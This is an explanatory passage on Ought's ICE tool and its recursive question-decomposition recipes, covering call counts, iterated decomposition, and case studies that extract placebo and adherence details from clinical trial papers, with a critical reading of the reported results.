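The detail pane can also distinguish a prompt's fixed wording from the text that the program inserts as it runs. If the developer wraps the prompt in a small helper function, the pane shows the inserted text in alternating colours, and pointing at a coloured part brings up the code that produced it. In the Primer's debate recipe, for example, two agents argue opposite sides of a question in turns of one or two sentences. Each prompt contains the same instructions, and the colours mark the agent's name, the number of turns left and the debate so far.

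### The recursive recipe

The recipe closest to HCH is in the Primer's chapter on amplification. In outline, it works like this:

```
answer(question, depth):
    background = empty
    if depth > 0:
        subquestions = model(prompt requesting subquestions)
        for each subquestion, in parallel:
            add it to background, with answer(subquestion, depth - 1)
    return model(prompt with background and question)
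```

Stuhlmüller and colleagues used a question about a dietary supplement, "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" At depth 0, the model answers the question directly. At depth 1, the model is first told to write two to five subquestions that each make sense to someone who has not seen the original question. It wrote five: what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, what its benefits for cognition are, and what its side effects on cognition are.

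The program then sends the five subquestions to the model separately. It puts the replies in a final prompt as relevant background information, repeats the original question and tells the model to use the background where it helps. At depth 2, the program answers each of the five subquestions by running the whole procedure on it.

In advance, the developer fixes the order of the steps, the depth, the wording of both prompts and the rule that all subquestions run at once. The model chooses the subquestions, and therefore the number of branches in the tree. The prompt calls for two to five subquestions, but the code does not enforce that range and treats every line of the model's reply as a subquestion, even a blank one. Anyone can see the tree's general shape by reading the code before a run, but only the trace shows which subquestions the model wrote.

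At depth 0, the model answered that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. At depth 1, it answered that the effect was mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others finding no significant effect. At depth 2, it answered that the effect was inconclusive and recommended more research.

The later answers are more cautious, but splitting the question may not have caused this apparent improvement. The subquestion about how creatine affects cognition rephrases the original question. In the run whose subanswers the Primer prints, the model answered that the evidence was mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others finding no effect. The depth-1 answer repeats this almost word for word, so the improvement could have come from asking the same question again in different words.

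The other subanswers were not all consistent with this one. According to one, creatine had improved cognition in healthy adults, while according to another, the research was inconclusive. The final prompt contains no instructions for handling such conflicts. The model answered every subquestion from what it had learned in training, without consulting any studies. This tutorial example has only one question and no gold standard, so it cannot show that deeper trees are more accurate.

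### Counting the calls

The cost of the recipe follows from the code. Let k be the number of subquestions at each node and T(d) the number of model calls at depth d. At depth 0 there is one call. At any greater depth, the program makes one call to get the subquestions and one to write the final answer, and it runs the whole recipe at depth d − 1 for each of the k subquestions:

T(0) = 1

T(d) = 2 + k·T(d − 1)

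With three subquestions per node, this gives 2 + 3·1 = 5 calls at depth 1, 2 + 3·5 = 17 at depth 2 and 2 + 3·17 = 53 at depth 3. The table also shows the counts for the smallest and largest numbers of subquestions specified in the prompt.

| Depth | Calls, k = 2 | Calls, k = 3 | Calls, k = 5 | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 37 | 5 |
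| 3 | 22 | 53 | 187 | 7 |

The developer sets the depth, but the cost also depends heavily on how many subquestions the model writes. At depth 3, a model that always writes five subquestions makes more than eight times as many calls as one that always writes two.

The last column shows how many rounds of calls must run one after another if the server can handle all parallel calls at once. Each extra level adds two rounds, one to request subquestions and one to combine the answers, so depth d takes 2d + 1 rounds. Waiting time therefore grows linearly with depth, while the number of calls grows exponentially. With k = 3, a tree of depth 10 needs 21 rounds but 118,097 calls. A tree of a few dozen model calls is much easier to rerun after each change than a Mosaic session was. ICE also caches past model calls, which may avoid some repeated calls when a program sends exactly the same prompt again.

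### How close the recipe comes to HCH

The recipe's central function is defined almost the same way as HCH(d). Every node runs the same procedure, starts with only its own question and returns a short written answer. The tree for comparing two transit plans takes seven copies of a person in HCH. It would take ten calls here, because each of the three nodes with subquestions needs two calls.

The person in HCH has more freedom, though. He can answer immediately, or ask one subquestion and read the reply before deciding what to ask next. The recipe requires subquestions at every level above the bottom, even for "What is cognition?", and asks them all at the same time. This is fast, but the model can't use one answer to choose the next question.

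Stuhlmüller and colleagues knew of these limits and set the improvements as exercises. Readers could add the questions from higher up the tree to each prompt, have the model ask subquestions one at a time, or let it decide whether to answer or keep asking. In another exercise, each node could also run a web search, do a calculation in Python or check an answer.

The Primer includes a recipe in which the model chooses one method from web search, computation and written reasoning. For "How many people live in Germany?", the model gave web search a probability of 99%. But comparing the logarithms of the American and Chinese populations requires looking up the figures and then calculating. The Primer leaves its chapter on choosing such a sequence of actions unwritten and refers readers to an example in the ICE repository. It therefore works through a rigid version of HCH and only sketches the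 flexible one.

The recipe also splits the work of a single node between two model calls, one that writes the subquestions and one that writes the answer. In HCH, the same person asks the subquestions and reads the replies, so he remembers why he asked. In the recipe, the second call has no memory of the first, and its prompt contains the subquestions and replies but no plan for combining them. A developer could fix this by having the first call write down its reasons for the subquestions and adding them to the second prompt.

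All the subanswers must also fit into that prompt. According to the Primer, models at the time had room for 2,048 tokens of about 3.5 characters each, or roughly 7,000 characters. Unlike Mosaic, this recipe has no pointers to longer texts and passes only plain text up the tree, so the nodes above cannot retrieve a detail that a subanswer leaves out.

The most important difference between the recipe and HCH is that the recipe uses a language model at every node instead of a person. The case for trusting HCH depends on that person's judgement. Unlike iterated amplification, the recipe involves no training, so the same model with the same weaknesses works at the top and bottom of the tree and does not improve between runs.

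### Improving a recipe step by step

In their work for Elicit, Reppert and colleagues relied mainly on steps that a developer had designed, with occasional choices by the model. That leaves the developer with the problem that participants in Relay and Mosaic had struggled with, namely how to find a decomposition that works. The Ought team's method, iterated decomposition, is to start with a crude one and let its failures show where it needs more detail:

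1. Write a minimal program. To find out what placebo a medical trial used, it might first pick the most relevant section of the paper and then have the model describe the placebo from that section.
2. Run the program on a set of test inputs that have gold-standard answers.
3. Score the results by hand or with a language model, using accuracy or another measure.
4. Trace the wrong answers to their source. The record shows whether the program picked the wrong section, or picked the right one and the model drew the wrong answer from it.
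5. Repair the step that failed. The developer might split it further, for instance by first listing the experiments in the paper and then asking about each one. Other repairs are to supply more text, have the model reason step by step, reword the prompt or change the model's settings.

The developer then repeats steps 2 to 5 until the program does well enough or the time or money runs out.

A word problem in the Primer shows how a model's written reasoning can help a developer find its mistake. Beth bakes "4x 2 dozen batches" of cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the expected answer is 6 each. The model answered 12. Its reasoning shows that it worked out there were eight batches, then mistakenly took each batch to be 24 cookies instead of 12. A developer who saw only the final answer would not know whether to work on how the model reads the question or on its arithmetic.

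Sometimes the best way to fix a step is to have ordinary code do it instead of the language model. Asked to multiply 578,921 by 12,312, the Primer's basic question-answering recipe gave 7,223,849,252, which is nearly a hundred million too high. In a revised recipe, the model only writes the expression and Python calculates it, which gives the correct 7,127,675,352. The model still has to decide what to calculate, but a person can quickly check the expression it writes.

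Iterated decomposition raised accuracy on held-out test sets for all three tasks that Reppert and colleagues tried. But the supervisor in their method is the developer, who checks the steps to improve the program and, as they state, always has access to the correct answer. The people deciding on a particle accelerator they do not understand have no such answer, so they would have to judge the steps on their own merits or trust that a program tuned on questions with known answers also works on theirs.

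The loop also gives final results more influence than the name "process supervision" suggests. Developers look for faulty steps when the final answer is wrong, so they have little reason to examine a bad step that happens to lead to a right answer. Choosing steps by score could therefore favour those that work on the test questions over those that make sense. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that they balanced decompositions that improve performance against ones that reflect ideal reasoning. Unlike in end-to-end training, a person makes each change and can refuse one that raises the score but makes the program harder to understand.

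That safeguard takes a developer's time at every repair. The authors tested this manual process in their experiments, but they expected it to be automated eventually and hoped the automated version could keep systems understandable as tasks became more complex.

### Other tools in 2022, and ICE today

ICE was one of several tools for combining model calls. Reppert and colleagues listed 35 works related to process supervision, of which 25 proposed new decompositions and only six contributed tools. The six included LangChain, a Python library for linking language models to each other or to other systems, and Dust, a web service and programming library for designing and deploying applications. Reppert and colleagues described both as mainly helping developers build applications. ICE focused on helping developers find out why an experimental program gave a bad answer, and its recipes could also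 run with a person in place of the model. This was a difference in emphasis, since the recursive recipe is a short piece of ordinary Python and a developer could write the same tree with other tools.

Development of ICE slowed early. The piwheels package listing for *ought-ice* shows five releases between November 2022 and February 2023, ending with version 0.5.0. By September 2023, most of Ought's former staff were working at Elicit (Ought, 2023).

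ICE was still public on Ought's GitHub page in March 2026, with 563 stars and 70 copies made by other users. It may still receive small updates, but there is little sign of an active community. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed 22 open issues and a latest change on 7 April, and did not list the project as archived. In early 2026, SourcePulse's *ice by oughtinc* listed the last commit as one month old, with no new issues or proposed changes in the preceding 30 days.

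## Case: finding and describing the placebo in a clinical trial

Reppert and colleagues began with a task about randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment group or a comparison group. A program receives the full text of a paper about such a trial and determines whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Ought called these two questions classification and description. It defined a placebo as something that imitates the treatment without its active ingredient, so that participants do not know which group they are in.

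Ought chose the placebo task partly because it was fairly easy. The team wanted to try decomposition where it would probably work and see whether anything unexpected went wrong. Success on this task is therefore only modest evidence that decomposition works for harder reasoning.

### Why reviewers ask about placebos

Many people use Elicit to review medical evidence, and they have to decide how much to trust each trial. A comparison with a placebo is usually stronger evidence than a comparison with no treatment, especially if participants could not tell whether they were receiving the treatment or the placebo.

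Reviewers also need to know what the placebo contained, not just that the trial had one. *TIDieR-Placebo* (Howick, Webster and colleagues, 2020) explains that in some trials of the flu drug oseltamivir, the placebo included dehydrocholic acid, presumably to imitate the drug's bitter taste. That acid can upset the stomach, so the comparison may have made the drug's stomach side effects look less common than they were.

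Papers often leave out details about the placebo. Howick and colleagues cite a 2010 review in which only 8.2% of drug trials and 26.7% of other trials described the placebo adequately. A program can't extract details that a paper omits, so even a perfect score on Ought's task would leave many reviewers without the information they need.

### The gold standards

Two workers on Surge, a data-labelling platform, separately wrote an answer for each trial. A trusted Ought worker then compared the two answers and wrote the final version, usually with substantial changes. The team also corrected errors it found while scoring the programs. These corrections improved the gold standard, but people are more likely to recheck an answer when a program disagrees with it, so errors that matched a program's output could have survived.

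Nearly every paper in the dataset that used a placebo stated this outright, but some cases were harder. One paper without a placebo still contained the word, because it listed "the absence of an attention-placebo control condition" among the study's limitations. For another paper, the gold-standard description was a daily placebo that participants could not distinguish from the treatment. The reader had to infer that participants could not tell the two apart from a passage about which group they thought they were in.

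Ought scored each trial separately, since one paper can report several. It scored descriptions only for trials that had a placebo, and counted a description as wrong if the program had classified the trial as having none. Otherwise the team judged whether the description was reasonably accurate and complete.

### Select-then-generate

The baseline was select-then-generate, the method Elicit already used to answer questions about papers. A small ranking model, monoT5, picks the paragraph that seems most relevant to the question. The program then gives only that paragraph to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with instructions to answer from the paragraph or reply that it does not mention the answer.

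*Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* explains the ranking step. MonoT5 receives a question and a passage, and its developers trained it to output "true" if the passage is relevant and "false" if it is not. To rank a passage, the program takes the model's raw scores for the two words, z(true) and z(false), and converts them into a probability:

relevance = exp(z(true)) / (exp(z(true)) + exp(z(false)))

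*The Expando-Mono-Duo Design Pattern for Text Ranking with Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2021) calls this a pointwise approach, because the model scores each passage without seeing the others.

Select-then-generate takes little compute because the large model runs only once, and it gives the user a single paragraph to check. But if monoT5 picks the wrong paragraph, the large model cannot correct the mistake.

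The baseline classified 71% of the test trials correctly. All 14 of its errors were trials in which it missed a placebo, and in each one monoT5 had failed to pick the passage that most clearly stated there was a placebo. In ten of these trials, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, it mentioned a placebo without describing it fully, and text-davinci-002 failed to conclude that the trial had used one.

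For a trial of vitamin C in severely ill patients, MonoT5 picked a paragraph that mentioned the placebo but didn't describe it. The paragraph reported results, comparing death rates in "the vitamin c group and the placebo group". Elsewhere, the paper described the placebo as an infusion of 5% dextrose in water, the same fluid that carried the vitamin.

The 71% classification score overstates how well the baseline found placebos. Of the 48 trials it covers, 28 had no placebo, so a program that always answered "no placebo" would have scored 58%. The baseline missed 14 of the 20 placebos and found six. It correctly described five of those six, which gives a description score of 25% because that score covers all 20 trials with a placebo.

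### The recipe on the azithromycin trial

Ought's team designed a replacement after reading papers in a separate validation set. They noticed that almost every paper clearly describes its "arms", the groups that a trial compares, and that if there is a placebo, one arm is usually labelled as the placebo. They also saw that many paragraphs contain evidence about the placebo, some of it contradictory. The new recipe has one branch for each observation. The arms branch follows how the team worked out the answer themselves, and the paragraph branch applies the same question to every paragraph.

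Their worked example is the antibiotic trial that also appears in the Primer. *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) compared communities whose young children received azithromycin twice a year with communities whose children received a placebo. The table shows a simplified run of the classification part.

| Branch | Step | Answer |
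|---|---|---|
| Arms | What were the trial arms? | Azithromycin, placebo |
| Arms | What did each arm receive? | The antibiotic; the same liquid without the antibiotic, in an identical bottle |
| Arms | Does any arm look like a placebo? | Yes |
| Arms | Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Yes |
| Arms | Verdict | Unclear |
| Paragraphs | Was there a placebo, according to each paragraph? | Yes, unclear, and so on |
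| Paragraphs | Verdict | Yes |
| Both | Combined verdict | Yes |

The language model answers the questions, and fixed rules produce the three verdicts. In the arms branch, a "yes" becomes "unclear" if participants could tell which arm they were in, because Ought's definition requires that a placebo could be mistaken for the real treatment. The final rule returns "yes" if one branch answers "yes" and the other does not contradict it.

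The paragraph branch returns "no" if any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, however many others indicate that there was one. If a paper on a placebo trial has 50 paragraphs and the model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering "no" on each, the verdict will be wrong about 40% of the time. The weakest-link rule in the film-review experiment had the same problem. The paragraph branch can work only if the model reliably answers "unclear" when a paragraph does not settle the question.

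### Ranking by comparison

To find the trial arms, the recipe first looks for the paragraphs that describe them by showing the language model two paragraphs at a time and asking which better answers the question. In the azithromycin paper, paragraph 7 reports that trachoma programmes have handed out more than 600 million doses of the drug. Paragraph 12 explains that the researchers assigned communities to azithromycin or placebo. Both are about giving people azithromycin, but only paragraph 12 names the arms, and the model chose it.

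The program repeats such comparisons until it has found the few best paragraphs, then puts them into one prompt to get the answer. Ought called this procedure "rank and answer". The recipe uses it to list the arms, describe each one, and finally describe the placebo.

*Covidex* (2020), which presents a search system for COVID-19 research, had already described pairwise ranking with a model trained to judge whether one passage is more relevant than another. Ought instead prompted a general language model to make the comparisons. Unlike pointwise scoring, pairwise ranking does not require a consistent scale of relevance across the whole paper, because the model only has to choose the better of two paragraphs. However, it can take many more calls. Scoring 50 paragraphs separately takes 50 calls, while comparing every pair would take 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. Finding only the best paragraph takes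 49 comparisons, and finding the top few takes somewhat more, so stopping there avoids most of the calls.

Rank and answer also lets the description draw on more than one paragraph, which the baseline does not. The team had noticed that the details of a placebo are often spread across a paper. For the azithromycin trial, the recipe's answer was that the placebo group received the liquid base of the azithromycin suspension, bottled and labelled identically to the drug. This matches the gold standard.

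### Results

Besides the Elicit baseline, Reppert and colleagues compared the recipe with two other simple methods.

The full-prompt method puts as much of the paper as will fit into one prompt and tells text-davinci-002 to think step by step about whether the study was placebo-controlled. It then asks for a one-word verdict and a one-sentence description. The model could handle 4,096 tokens (roughly 14,000 characters by the Primer's estimate), including its own answer, so most of a long paper would not fit.

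The keyword method uses no language model. It classifies a trial as having no placebo if the paper contains words like "open-label", which means participants knew what they were getting. Otherwise, if the paper contains words like "placebo", it answers "yes" and copies the first sentence with such a word as the description. If not, it answers "no".

| Method | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
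|---|---|---|
| Elicit baseline | 71% | 25% |
| Full prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Keywords | 94% | 10% |
| Ought's recipe | 98% | 65% |

A variant of the baseline that let text-davinci-002 choose the paragraph did slightly worse than monoT5 here, with 65% and 10%.

In classification, the recipe gave 47 correct answers and the Elicit baseline gave 34. A gap this large would be very rare if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.0004).

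The evidence on description is weaker. The recipe described 13 placebos correctly and the baseline five, with a p-value of 0.025. The full-prompt method described six, and the p-value for that comparison is 0.06, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With only 20 trials, the recipe's score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Ought's own team also decided which descriptions were complete enough, and each one counts for five percentage points.

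There are two further reasons to be cautious about the numbers. An appendix gives the test set as 61 trials from 47 papers, but the published classification scores cover 48 trials, and Reppert and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also call the test set "held-out", meaning that they did not use it to develop the recipe, but the 14 classification errors in their diagnosis and the 15 description errors they discuss with them match the numbers implied by the baseline's test scores. They may have counted these errors after finishing the recipe. If they studied them beforehand, the recipe had an advantage on these trials that it would not have on new papers.

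Most of the improvement in description came from finding placebos that the baseline had missed. In 14 of its 15 failures, the baseline answered that there was no placebo, so it never attempted a description. Reppert and colleagues add that an attempt would have failed anyway, because monoT5 had not picked the necessary passages. They did not test the parts of rank and answer separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from comparing paragraphs in pairs and how much from letting the model read several of them.

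The full-prompt result depends heavily on the models of the time. Reppert and colleagues write that their decompositions mostly helped the model make better use of long texts. A model that can take in a whole paper at once needs that help less. The full-prompt method had to cut papers short, so its poor score doesn't show how such a model would do. Even with a larger prompt, though, a user of the full-prompt method cannot easily tell which part of the paper the answer came from.

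### The branch modelled on human reasoning

When the recipe's designers read the traces in ICE, they found that almost all of the improvement in classification came from the paragraph branch. The arms branch, which followed their own reasoning, had contributed almost nothing, so the 98% does not show that the recipe worked as they intended.

One step was responsible. Whenever the arms branch tentatively identified a placebo, the model also answered that participants might be able to tell which arm they were in, and the rule changed the verdict to "unclear". In the azithromycin trial this answer was wrong. Keenan and colleagues state that participants did not know which treatment they were getting and that the placebo looked the same and came in identical bottles with identical labels. Two steps earlier, the model had written "in an identical bottle" in its description of the placebo arm.

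Reasoning like a human reader may still be a good way to find a placebo. In the worked example, the arms branch had the right answer until the question about blinding. A better prompt for that step, or a rule that gave it less weight, might have fixed the branch. Reppert and colleagues report no score for a repaired version, so we don't know how well it would have done.

It does show that a good final score reveals little about the individual steps. The combined verdict was correct because the paragraph branch made up for the arms branch. A team working only from final scores could have concluded that imitating expert reasoning had worked, but the trace showed otherwise. The faulty step still stayed in the final recipe, and with only one wrong classification left, the debugging loop gave the team little reason to repair it.

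The paragraph branch succeeded because researchers normally state plainly somewhere in a medical paper that the trial had a placebo, and a reader who sees only that paragraph can recognise it. The branch read every paragraph, instead of relying on a single one as the baseline did, and needed hardly any reasoning that combined them. In the film-review experiment, judges went wrong when the meaning of a passage depended on sentences they could not see.

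### What the keyword rule adds

The strong results from single paragraphs led the team to wonder whether a much simpler program could do the same job. The keyword rule, which searches for a few words and takes almost no compute, classified 45 of the 48 trials correctly. That was two fewer than the recipe, a difference that could easily be chance. The rule also did far better than either of the simple methods that used a language model, and captured most of the recipe's gain.

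The keyword result suggests that the problem was easy and the baseline was weak. Without that result, a reader would probably conclude from the rise from 71% to 98% that decomposition had solved a problem that was hard for language models. Ought deserves some credit for publishing the comparison, because it undercuts the recipe's most impressive number.

When it came to describing the placebo, however, the keyword rule got only two of 20 right, against 13 for the recipe. This gap is too large to put down to chance, even in such a small sample. The first sentence that contains the word "placebo" rarely explains what the placebo was. Describing it means finding the relevant details, which may be several pages apart, and putting them together. This is the better evidence that the recipe did something a trivial program could not, although it still failed on about a third of the placebos.

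Ought replied to the keyword result that such rules do not generalise to harder and more ambiguous tasks. Its example was adherence, or how closely participants stuck to their assigned treatment. One paper reports that all the adolescents "completed all 3 study visits", and another that 49 of 63 participants completed six weeks of treatment. Neither sentence contains the word "adherence", so it would be hard to find both with a short list of keywords.

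The reply is plausible, and the description scores support it. But Reppert and colleagues give only examples of wording, with no score for a keyword rule on adherence. The branch about trial arms was also specific to placebos. Only the simpler parts of the recipe, asking the question about every paragraph and ranking the paragraphs before answering, could apply to other questions.

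## Case: participant flow in trials, and questions about research papers

Elicit offered about 20 preset questions about a paper, but users could also type their own. Ought therefore needed methods that worked for questions its engineers had never seen. In their second study, Reppert and colleagues mostly looked for subject-independent changes to select-then-generate, the baseline from the placebo study. They developed these changes on a harder question about clinical trials, then tried the best ones on papers about language processing.

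### The task

Participants in trials drop out, skip doses or never start the treatment. If a trial finds only a small effect, a reader needs to know whether the treatment was weak or people didn't take it. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a reporting guideline for randomised trials, includes a diagram for showing how participants moved through a trial. In Ought's experience, only about half of recent trial papers had one, and many of those diagrams were incomplete.

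Ought's long-term aim was to generate a complete diagram for every trial. The study covered a smaller task: listing the experiments in a paper, listing the arms of each experiment, and stating how well participants in each arm adhered to their treatment.

The first two parts are fairly easy to score, because a list is right if it contains everything in the gold standard and nothing else. Adherence is harder, because it usually needs a sentence or two and people can disagree about what belongs in it. In one paper, three of 43 men dropped out during treatment, one because of compliance problems, another because of a positive drug test and the third because of a car accident. The gold standard mentioned only the first man, so Ought marked an answer that listed all three as wrong.

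Papers also often leave adherence out. The text of the papers gave information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms in the test set (41%), so the program first had to decide whether there was anything to report. Flow diagrams may hold some of the missing numbers, but software could not always read them. Elicit still could not extract information from flowcharts when Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues tested it in the late summer of 2024 (*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, 2025).

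### What went wrong in the baseline

The baseline, which Reppert and colleagues called reasonably strong, got 53% of the adherence answers right. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have been right for 79 of the 135 arms, or 59%.

Of the baseline's 64 errors, 51 (80%) were false negatives, meaning that it answered "not mentioned" when the paper did discuss adherence. Only 56 arms had any adherence information, and three more of the baseline's answers left out important details, so it fully answered the question for at most two of those arms. Almost all of its score came from arms with no adherence information.

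Paragraph selection caused all 51 false negatives. In each case, MonoT5 had picked a paragraph without the answer, so text-davinci-002's output that the excerpt did not mention it was correct, but the program treated this as an answer about the whole paper.

With perfect paragraph selection and the same answering step, accuracy rose to 77%. Selection was therefore the larger problem, but even given the right paragraphs, the model would have answered wrongly or incompletely for almost a quarter of the arms.

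### Training a classifier, or writing a better prompt

The team first tried to train a better selector by fine-tuning two open language models, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The fine-tuning method adjusts only a small set of weights and can work with as few as 20 examples. Relevant paragraphs are rare, and finding examples by hand would have been slow, so the team used several weak classifiers to search thousands of papers for candidates. Experts then corrected the candidates on which the classifiers agreed.

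On held-out examples, accuracy at recognising paragraphs about adherence rose from 72% to 94%. The F1 score for selecting relevant paragraphs, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.77, compared with 0.10 for the baseline.

The team set fine-tuning aside anyway, because each new kind of question would need more data and training, and the classifier's choices were harder to interpret than those of some later methods. The team published no final adherence score for a program that used the classifier, so it can't be compared with the eventual winner on the full task.

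Another approach was to write a special prompt for each subtask. One prompt presented the papers as exercises in an imaginary textbook on evaluating trials. The team found that this made the model less likely to make things up, since textbook answers rarely go beyond the material in the exercise. A different prompt imitated a post on a statistics forum, which improved the model's arithmetic. Reppert and colleagues report considerable gains on particular subtasks but did not test these prompts systematically. They wanted methods that would carry over to other questions, and they expected such tricks to be less necessary with later models.

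### Scoring a paragraph by one sentence

The method they kept makes use of something the baseline already did well. Text-davinci-002 could usually tell when a paragraph did not answer the question, so the team had it check every paragraph instead of only the one that monoT5 had picked:

1. The program puts one paragraph and the question into the baseline's prompt, which tells the model to answer from the excerpt or say that the answer is not there.
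2. The model does not write a reply. The program adds a fixed one, "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt", and looks up how probable the model finds each token of it.
3. The program combines these probabilities into one score for the paragraph.
4. After scoring every paragraph, it keeps those for which the fixed sentence is improbable. The model then answers the question from all of them together, in the order they have in the paper.

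If the sentence consists of t tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the score is

s = exp( (1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | prompt, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the reply "not mentioned", which is the inverse of its perplexity. A high score means that the model gives this reply a high probability, so the paragraph is probably useless. A low score suggests that another reply is more likely, probably because the paragraph contains an answer.

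The numbers in the following example are invented, and the sentence has only four tokens to keep the arithmetic short. The question is how well participants in the drug arm adhered to their treatment.

| Paragraph (invented) | Token probabilities | Product | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial took place at three clinics. | 0.64, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.4096 | 0.8 |
| Adherence in the placebo arm was good. | 0.49, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.2401 | 0.7 |
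| In the drug arm, 49 of 63 people finished. | 0.04, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.0256 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the program keeps only the third paragraph. The scores differ mainly because of the first token, since the rest of the sentence is easy to predict once it has begun. Averaging over all the tokens shrinks the differences. The first token is 16 times as probable for the first paragraph as for the third, but the score is only twice as high. Averaging doesn't change the ranking, because the program uses the same sentence for every paragraph.

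The second paragraph shows a mistake that monoT5 often made. It picked passages that discussed adherence, but in the wrong arm. In many such cases the new method preferred a passage about the right arm, even if it only alluded to adherence. A paragraph's topic matters less here than whether the model could use it to answer this question.

The Primer's recipe, in the chapter *Finding relevant paragraphs*, ranks paragraphs by the probability of "Yes". The new score comes from the same prompt the model uses to answer. Reppert and colleagues report no comparison of the two, so the unusual wording may matter less than having a large model read every paragraph.

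The new method raised recall on adherence from 0.09 to 0.76. Some of that increase comes from keeping several paragraphs, since the baseline kept just one. The method needs training data only to set the threshold, which the team did once for all tasks, leaning slightly towards keeping too much. It uses more compute than the baseline because the large model has to process every paragraph.

### Which additions helped

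The team tested several additions to the new selection method. In the table, every row below the first includes it.

| Version | Experiments | Arms | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| New selection | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| + pruning | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| + examples for selecting | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| + examples for selecting, and pruning | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| + added context | 65% | 75% | 54% |
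| + examples for answering | 70% | 86% | 70% |

The first round of selection judged each paragraph alone and kept many irrelevant ones, so the team added a second round, called pruning, in which the model looked at all the selected paragraphs together and chose again. For the experiments question, pruning raised precision from 0.14 to 0.29 but cut recall from 0.77 to 0.54. The final answers about experiments improved slightly, while those about arms and adherence got worse. Irrelevant paragraphs did limited harm because the answering step could often ignore them, but it could not use a paragraph that pruning had removed.

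The team also tried making paragraphs easier to understand alone by having a model add explanations from the preceding text in square brackets. For example, the model would add the name of the event to "it was headlined by Prince". Workers in Mosaic had faced the same difficulty whenever they received a subquestion without its context. The added context helped with listing experiments, but for adherence it mostly added noise because the relevant passages usually made sense already.

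Putting several expert examples in the prompt before the new question helped most. Each example consisted of a question, a supporting paragraph and the answer an expert had written from it. The team had seen in the traces that the model's answers often did not match the level of detail people wanted, and the examples helped with this. Asked about a trial of food supplements in nursing homes, the model had answered that compliance was good. With examples in the prompt, it added that daily intake averaged about 400 kcal. Examples chosen at random from the development set were good enough.

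The same technique helped less with selection. The team tried including negative examples, meaning paragraphs that did not answer the question. But it had counted every paragraph the experts had not marked as negative, and this was often wrong. Using only positive examples worked better. Even so, adding examples to the selection step lowered the scores for arms and adherence.

The new selection method raised adherence from 53% to 61%, and the answering examples raised it to 70%, so selection added eight percentage points and the examples nine. Reppert and colleagues credit the examples with the whole increase. By the same step-by-step comparison, added context lowered the arms score from 78% to 75%, although they present it as an improvement on the baseline's 55%. Four of the six new versions scored below the 59% for always answering "not mentioned".

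The winning version is better than the baseline by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006 for adherence). The p-value treats all 135 answers as independent, but arms of the same trial often share an answer, and the paper acknowledges that the true value is somewhat higher. The researchers also scored all seven versions on the test set, which slightly favours the one that scored highest. For experiments and arms, the paper reports 50 test cases each, but 55% of 50 is 27.5, so either the researchers awarded half marks or the number of cases was different.

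### How the errors changed

The winning version made 40 errors on adherence, down from 64, and they were of a different kind.

| Error | Baseline | Winning version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed information in the paper | 51 | 18 |
| Gave an answer when there was none | 6 | 12 |
| Made something up | 4 | 0 |
| Left out important details | 3 | 0 |
| Included irrelevant information | 1 | 6 |
| Answered a different question | 0 | 4 |
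| Published total | 64 | 40 |

The baseline's figures add up to 65, one more than the published total, which does not affect the comparison.

A program that looks at more text finds more answers, but also more passages that only resemble answers. For one paper that did not mention adherence, the program reported that 149 children had entered the study and that researchers had followed each for two years. This may well be true, but it does not show whether the children stuck to their treatment.

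The rise in overall score from 53% to 70% understates the improvement. If the last ten errors in the best program's column all concern arms with information, that program answered 28 of those 56 arms correctly, while the baseline answered at most two. This difference matters more to a reviewer who wants to know about adherence, but it also means the best program was right on only about half of the arms with information.

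Correcting some of the remaining errors requires inference rather than a better search. In a laboratory study of alcohol, the program answered that participants were sober at the start and then watched a documentary about South Africa. According to the gold standard, adherence was probably 100%, because the whole study lasted two hours and began right after participants were assigned to their groups. A careful reader can infer this even if no paragraph states it.

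### The test on QASPER

To see whether the methods worked outside medicine, the team used QASPER, a dataset of 5,049 questions about 1,585 natural language processing papers (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021, *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*). People who worked in the field wrote the questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract, so they could not simply borrow wording from the full text. Other practitioners then read the paper, answered the questions and marked the evidence.

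Finding the evidence is difficult. Among answerable questions that rely only on text, 55.5% need evidence from more than one paragraph. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), a common keyword-ranking method put a relevant paragraph first for only 22.7% of questions. This supports Ought's argument, made in response to its own keyword result in the placebo study, that keyword rules would fail on less predictable questions.

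The team took 100 questions from QASPER, leaving out those that needed a table or figure. Ought's engineers judged whether each answer meant the same as an expert's. The benchmark's usual metric is a version of F1 that measures shared words, so it gives no credit for "true" when the expert wrote "yes". The examples in the prompt came from other QASPER questions.

| Version | Correct in meaning | Word overlap (F1) |
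|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38% | 15% |
| New selection | 55% | 21% |
| + pruning | 53% | 20% |
| + examples for answering | 69% | 32% |

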